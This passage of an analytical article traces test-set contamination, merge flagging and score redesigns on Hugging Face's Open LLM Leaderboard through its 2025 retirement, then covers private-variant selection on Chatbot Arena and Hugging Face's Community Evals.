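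*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoDeC, a newer method that would have removed the need for a reference model. CoDeC measures how confidently a model predicts an item, first alone and then preceded by another item from the same dataset. The extra item usually raises confidence if the dataset is new to the model, but tends to lower it if the model has memorised the dataset. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items on which confidence falls. It separated datasets that 13 models had trained on from unseen ones almost perfectly, and 100 items were enough for a stable estimate. When a model was fine-tuned on a dataset, its score for that dataset rose above 90%.

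CoDeC alone would not have been enough to enforce the leaderboard's rules. A model that Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned on some MMLU questions also got a high CoDeC score for MMLU questions it had never seen. A model trained on GSM8K's training set, which was allowed, would therefore probably look much like one trained on the test set. Testing with paraphrased questions separates these cases better. In Xiao and Cheng's data, the two models trained only on a legitimate training set showed no sign of contamination under this method. But it misses models trained on paraphrases of the test questions, and Xiao and Cheng needed a comparison with newly written questions to catch those.

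The most pessimistic result comes from a TU Wien thesis, *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks* (Mathis, 2025). Mathis collected 100 maths problems, half of which were in the tested models' pretraining data, the web text used in the long first stage of training. None of the detection methods he tried could reliably tell the two halves apart, even in combination. Pretraining mixes such problems with huge amounts of other text and leaves weaker traces than fine-tuning does, so the result matters more for whether GSM8K was in Mistral-7B's training data than for the Nectar fine-tunes.

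The decisive evidence in the first flag of version 2 came from searching the training data. In *FLAG*, fblgit reported Homer-v0.5, a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, after an unusual jump on the MATH benchmark. The report included a test of how well a model could continue the benchmark's text. Homer was right 38.8% of the time, against 37.5% for Qwen's official chat version, which is weak evidence of contamination. Homer's developer, newsbang, then searched the data and found problems that matched MATH test questions except for a changed number. They came from OpenMathInstruct-2, a public dataset from Nvidia. newsbang accepted the flag and began cleaning the data. The maintainers said they still hadn't found a systematically reliable detection method.

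### Hiding the merges

Flagging models one at a time was slow compared with the rate at which merges were submitted. In December 2023, ajibawa-2023 complained in *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models* that developers put effort into fine-tuning a model, only for someone to merge it with others and overtake them. The maintainers didn't want a separate ranking, because some merges were high quality, so they introduced a voluntary "merge" tag instead. Phil337 predicted that the tag would make no real difference without a filter.

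Soon afterwards, the maintainers announced in *Merge tags for MoE models* that the leaderboard would hide merges by default, along with "moerges", mixture-of-experts models whose experts are existing models. The filter relied on developers to tag their models correctly, so untagged merges remained visible. A volunteer, adamo1139, searched the top models for untagged merges, and the maintainers flagged them. The rules in *Flagging models with incorrect tags* also covered fine-tunes of merges, even if someone else had done the merging.

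Some models were flagged by mistake, including SUS-Chat-34B (a direct fine-tune of the base model Yi-34B), two of adamo1139's own fine-tunes, and Mistral AI's official Mixtral Instruct. According to adamo1139, the maintainers at first had no way to remove a mistaken flag. In *False Flagging*, Walmart-the-bag objected that Misted-7b, which really was a merge, was older than the tag it was supposed to have. The maintainers offered to lift the flag once the developer added the tag. Because the same flag was also used for training on test data, a missing tag could make a model look dishonest to anyone who didn't read the linked discussion.

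Developers who disclosed nothing were harder to deal with. adamo1139 suspected that WestSeverus-7B-DPO and WestLake-7B-v2 were merged or contaminated, but one had an empty default model card and the developer of the other called the data proprietary. The maintainers already required model cards to be a minimum length and had no good way to demand more. They thought large companies had set the example by publishing less and less about their own models.

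Incorrect disclosures could also mislead. In *Questionable results for the current top models*, ammarali32 rebuilt the top two models from the parts named on their cards and got 62 on TruthfulQA, while the leaderboard showed 79. The card had named the wrong base model. Under version 2 of the leaderboard, in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit was still finding merges that developers had submitted as something else, including one with the word "merged" in its description. The maintainers promised to flag any that users reported.

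Under this system, developers could usually avoid the flag that came with listing Turdus as a parent by listing no parents at all. A user in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* asked for automatic contamination checks out of fairness to the developers who had been open.

### What the ranking was for

Some users liked the flagged models. One, who played fantasy games with chatbots, found go-bruins-v2.1.1 better than any of the 20B models he had used. Another preferred it for dialogue and humour. Phil337 agreed that it was more balanced than earlier 7B models, and his own favourite, trinity-v1, was flagged as well. But on his set of hard questions, Mixtral Instruct (leaderboard average 72.6) got most right, while go-bruins (about 75) got nearly all wrong. He later wrote that merges scoring around 76 performed about as well as an ordinary fine-tune scoring 66.7.

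These impressions are all informal, but they are compatible, because a model can be good at interactive stories and bad at logic. New questions could settle whether a 7B merge matches Mixtral on hard problems, but whether that should decide its rank depends on what the reader wants from a model. Fourrier told the fantasy player much the same, saying that an inflated GSM8K score may not be a big deal if you don't care how well a model does maths. Another user, Mino24she, considered real-world quality irrelevant because a ranking implies a competition, and competitors should start on equal terms.

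The maintainers argued for hiding merges because their lineage is hard to trace. Someone who fine-tunes Llama knows the base model and the data added to it, but nobody can reconstruct what went into "merges of merges of merges of deleted models", as the maintainers put it in reply to gate369 in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*. Test data can therefore slip in unnoticed. They had also observed that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, good test results often did not carry over to actual use. They thought most visitors wanted a model to use or build on, and that unclear data and licences are a problem for those visitors even if the scores are right.

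gate369 had reached first place several times with merges that most visitors never saw. The complaint was that the leaderboard put merges behind the same default filter as flagged and deleted models, which made an ordinary technique look shameful. That is a fair point about the design. Hiding merges because their history is unclear is a judgement about a whole category, and a developer who had carefully chosen clean parents had no way to get an exemption. In the course of the discussion gate369 came to think that repeated merging did spread contamination and that developers should choose parents more responsibly, but this doesn't answer the complaint about how the leaderboard presented them.

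fblgit attacked the flags themselves, comparing them to the Salem witch trials. If the maintainers flagged Intel's neural-chat over GSM8K, they would have to flag practically every 7B model in the top 50, and they would bury real progress along with the cheating. A few leaked maths problems, fblgit argued, don't add two points on ARC. The better course was to replace GSM8K, as Hugging Face later did in version 2, and run the models again. fblgit had an interest in this, since the maintainers had flagged one of the UNA models, but the argument about GSM8K holds up well. If the base model is already suspect, flags on individual fine-tunes can't repair the test. The argument about ARC is shakier, given how little of the leaders' advantage carried over to SciQ.

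Labonne agreed with fblgit that GSM8K and TruthfulQA were bad tests. He saw no contradiction between rating the current merges highly and asking for his own to be flagged. The models could stay on Hugging Face's site for anyone who liked them and only had to be left out of the default view of the ranking.

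## The 2024 redesign, the 2025 retirement and what followed

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests, including GSM8K, which fblgit had urged it to replace. Hugging Face gave three reasons in its announcement of version 2. Models had caught up with people on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, so these tests no longer separated the better models (saturation). Some newer models showed signs of contamination, particularly on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The tests also had errors. Other groups had found wrong answers in MMLU's answer key, and wordy models had lost points on GSM8K because of the rule of stopping at the first colon.

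Fourrier said in the Latent Space interview that people score in the 80s on MMLU partly because some of the official answers are wrong, so people lose points for answering those questions correctly. A model that scores above the human level has therefore learned to give some wrong answers, and she took this as a sign that such models had usually seen the test.

### Six new tests

Hugging Face looked for tests that models had generally not been trained on "as of today". Only GPQA had restricted access to keep models from being trained on it later.

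| Test | What a model has to do | Protection against contamination |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four. | Little. The questions are public, and many are reworked from MMLU. |
| GPQA | Answer PhD-level science questions that are hard for non-experts even with a web search. | Some. Users must get past an access gate, and the makers ask people not to publish examples. |
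| MuSR | Solve murder mysteries and similar puzzles of about 1,000 words. | Some. The test was new, and an algorithm generates the problems, so its makers could produce more. |
| MATH Level 5 | Solve the hardest problems from a collection of high-school competition maths. | Little. The problems are public, and MetaMathQA already included variations on the collection's training questions. |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as using no capital letters. | Some. There is no single answer to memorise, but developers can train on the same kinds of instruction. |
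| BBH | Do 23 varied tasks, from logic to detecting sarcasm. | Little. The tasks are public and older than the leaderboard. |

The redesign mainly made the tests harder and kept them open. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *Challenging Human-Level Models* contrasted them with the private tests that the companies Vals.AI and Scale AI had built. Because Hugging Face's tests were open, close copies of MATH questions could end up in a fine-tuning dataset, as they did in Homer's.

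### A new average and a new queue

Version 2 also changed how the leaderboard combined the scores. Guessing earns about 50% on a test with two options and nothing on a test where the model has to write out a number, so a plain average gives models credit for luck on some tests. Hugging Face therefore rescaled each score:

normalized score = 100 × (raw score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Here chance is the score that random guessing would earn, and any result below it counts as 0. The announcement compared two imaginary models on a test with written answers and a test with two options:

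| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers, raw and normalized | 0 | 10 |
| Two options, raw | 52 | 40 |
| Two options, normalized | 4 | 0 |
| Average of raw scores | 26 | 25 |
| Average of normalized scores | 2 | 5 |

Model A has a higher raw score than Model B because of lucky guesses, but it can't really do either task, while Model B can do a little of one.

Normalization also changes how much a raw point counts on each test. Above chance, one extra raw point adds 2 normalized points on a two-option test, 1.33 on a four-option test and 1.11 on MMLU-Pro. This makes the average fairer, but it doesn't make contamination less rewarding, because each test still makes up a sixth of the average and normalization enlarges any gain on a multiple-choice test.

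Hugging Face also changed which models it tested first. Many models in version 1, including some near the top, had few users. In version 2, Hugging Face account holders could vote for submitted models, and those with the most votes were tested first. The company also made a list called "maintainer's choice", which included models from large companies, start-ups, volunteer groups and individual developers. These models had priority for testing, and visitors could use the list to navigate the ranking. Both measures made it less worthwhile to submit many variants of one merge, though neither detected contamination.

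### What the new ranking showed

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first with an average of 43.02, and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct was second with 36.67. Some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places. Abacus.AI's Smaug-72B stayed in the top ten, in sixth place.

The Latent Space hosts thought the models that moved most were probably overfitted to the old tests or contaminated. That is plausible for some of them, but models with neither problem would have moved too, because Hugging Face had replaced every test, changed the formula for the average and begun supporting the chat formats that many models use. The first top ten is also weak evidence about the merges that had led version 1, because Hugging Face started with the models on its own list and had not yet tested most of the merges.

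A low score could also have an innocent explanation. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA, while its base model scored 19.67. Each GPQA question has four options, so these normalized scores correspond to about 29% and 40% correct. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive fine-tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge.

The comparison between GSM8K and MATH looked more promising as a test for contamination. Scores on the two generally rose together, but some models with high GSM8K scores got almost nothing on MATH. These models may have memorised GSM8K questions or been trained only on that kind of problem. They may also have been able to do grade-school arithmetic but not competition maths, since Hugging Face had kept only the hardest level of MATH. Answer format also affected scores. Chat models often scored well below their base models, apparently because their answers were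 too long. Several other models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, did decently on MATH but had scored 0 on GSM8K because of the colon problem.

### Correct answers marked wrong

The format problem was large. On 14 February 2025, Hugging Face reported in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* that it had rescored all 3,751 models submitted to version 2 on the 1,324 MATH problems. Until then, a model had to end its answer with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." If it wrote "So it's 1/9" instead, the software found no answer and marked the response wrong. Even when the software found the answer, it could misread a percentage sign or an interval, or fail to recognise that "k = 1" and "1" meant the same thing.

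In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes had asked the maintainers about a large score gap between that model and its base model, and passed on another user's observation that the leaderboard had rejected correct answers. The maintainers replied that the Instruct model didn't follow the format of the worked examples in the prompt, a problem they had already seen with Llama 3.1.

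With the new software, the average model got 61 more MATH answers right, a gain of 4.66 points. This adds only about 0.8 points to a six-test average, but the gains were very uneven. Qwen models' MATH scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores nearly tripled, because these models usually put the answer in a box, which the old software couldn't read. The top four models in the overall ranking kept their places, but many others rose 200 places or more.

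A near-zero MATH score in June 2024 was therefore poor evidence that a model had cheated on GSM8K. Some of the suspicious models may have written their answers in the wrong format. Hugging Face did not report how many of them improved after the rescoring, which would have helped test this explanation.

### First place by repeating layers

*LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) described how RYS-XLarge took first place on version 2 in mid-2024 by a method that involved no training. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, one after another. David Noel Ng, a developer in Munich, copied seven layers from the middle of the stack so that the text passed through them twice. The follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, reported that Ng chose the layers by running hard maths questions and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, on two gaming graphics cards.

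The model card, which Ng posted as dnhkng, supports most of this account. It gives an average of 44.75, higher than Qwen2-72B-Instruct's opening score. The follow-up describes the starting point as Qwen2-72B, but the card lists calme-2.1-qwen2-72b. Ng changed no weights in that model, which another developer, MaziyarPanahi, had already fine-tuned from Qwen2-72B.

The card also reports a 2.61% improvement over the parent. This is a relative figure, so the parent must have averaged about 43.6, already slightly more than Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Repeating the layers added about 1.1 points to the average. MuSR rose by about 3.6 points and MATH by 2.9, while IFEval fell by 1.7. With 1,324 problems, the MATH score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so part of the MATH gain could be luck.

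Repeating layers adds no training data, so it can't introduce test questions, though it would preserve any that the parent model had memorised. Ng didn't use the leaderboard's tests to choose the layers either. The result is therefore a good example of how an odd derivative of someone else's model could reach first place without new contamination. MaziyarPanahi soon fine-tuned RYS-XLarge and took first place, and by Ng's count the top four models all used the method at that point.

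### The retirement

In mid-2024 Fourrier expected to replace the tests again. When the Latent Space hosts asked what would happen once MMLU-Pro was no longer useful, she answered, "And then we do Leaderboard v3." Hugging Face never released that version. On 14 March 2025 Hugging Face's Ben Burtenshaw wrote in a post that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". The evaluation team's page at Hugging Face lists it as an archived project with over 11,000 models evaluated. Burtenshaw gave no reason for the retirement in his post, and neither does Fourrier on her own site, where she describes the leaderboard as past work.

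Burtenshaw recommended other leaderboards, including Chatbot Arena, and thought sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. Some users, like Quazim0t0, were grateful for the time the Open LLM Leaderboard had lasted. Another replied angrily to Burtenshaw that Hugging Face had given up the definitive leaderboard, which had only needed new tests every few months. This user proposed moving big models to a separate, perhaps paid, leaderboard to cut computing costs, and complained that the recommended alternatives mostly ranked the model providers' own heavily prepared entries.

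The complaint was exaggerated in places, but people who fine-tuned 7B models at home did lose a free way to have them tested and ranked alongside Meta's, and Chatbot Arena did not replace it.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns millions of these votes into a score for each model. Since visitors keep writing new prompts, there is no fixed set of questions and answers for developers to train their models on.

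Companies can still choose which Arena results to show. In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies had tested many private variants of a model and published only the score of the one they released. The researchers counted 27 variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. Many of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclosed this.

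The highest of several scores is probably partly due to luck, as with the many similar merges on the Open LLM Leaderboard. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same 8B model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a 32B model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

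LMArena, which runs the Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the two identical models had overlapping margins of error, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could test variants if there was capacity. It estimated the benefit of selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this benefit disappears as new votes come in.

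The overlap is consistent with the argument, because the bias arises from picking the higher of two noisy scores. The dispute is about the size of the bias. The margins in the experiment were about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the higher-scoring of two identical models would score about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20 points too high. More votes would shrink both figures, which fits LMArena's lower estimate. LMArena was also right to object to the paper's simulation, because its result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

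LMArena argued that when variants really do differ, picking the best one is partly just good development. The same applies to choosing the best of several merges. But a variant may be better only at what the ranking measures. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with increasing amounts of Arena data and raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't directly carry over to human votes.

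LMArena nevertheless announced that it would state explicitly that all providers may test several variants. If a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would also label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

### Community Evals and the limits of secret tests

In February 2026 Hugging Face returned to rankings with a system that leaves most of the testing to others. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) explained that a benchmark dataset's page can host a leaderboard that collects scores from model pages. Anyone can propose a score for any model and link to a source, such as a paper or a log of the test run. Each benchmark has a file specifying how to run it, and a badge marks results that can be reproduced. The company planned to begin with four benchmarks, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA were among the first to go live.

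The original leaderboard was meant to replace scores from different sources. Community Evals accepts such scores again, but with a common specification and a public history of changes. Its obvious weakness is that a model's developer can close other people's proposals and hide results. Hugging Face said the system would not stop people from training on test sets.

Secret questions would make that much harder, but they don't necessarily keep a test useful. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the best and fifth-best scores on each one:

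R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

A gap of half the standard error gives an index of 0.78, which the team classed as high saturation, while a gap of twice the standard error gives 0.02. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated, and the private benchmarks were no less saturated than the public ones.

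Only four of the 60 were private, however, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The total of 29 also depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. A test with 1,324 questions, the size of the leaderboard's MATH test, therefore counts as if it had about 36. At scores around 50%, it would be rated highly saturated if the top five models were within 7 points of each other. With the real number of questions, the limit would be about 1.2 points. When the team used the real numbers, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% of them remained in the same one of the five saturation categories.

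The finding about private tests is still plausible, because a benchmark can saturate without a leak. Models can improve at the task itself until the best ones all score about the same. HellaSwag would eventually have stopped separating good models even if nobody outside Hugging Face had seen it. But a secret test set would have kept TruthfulQA's questions out of the fine-tuning datasets.
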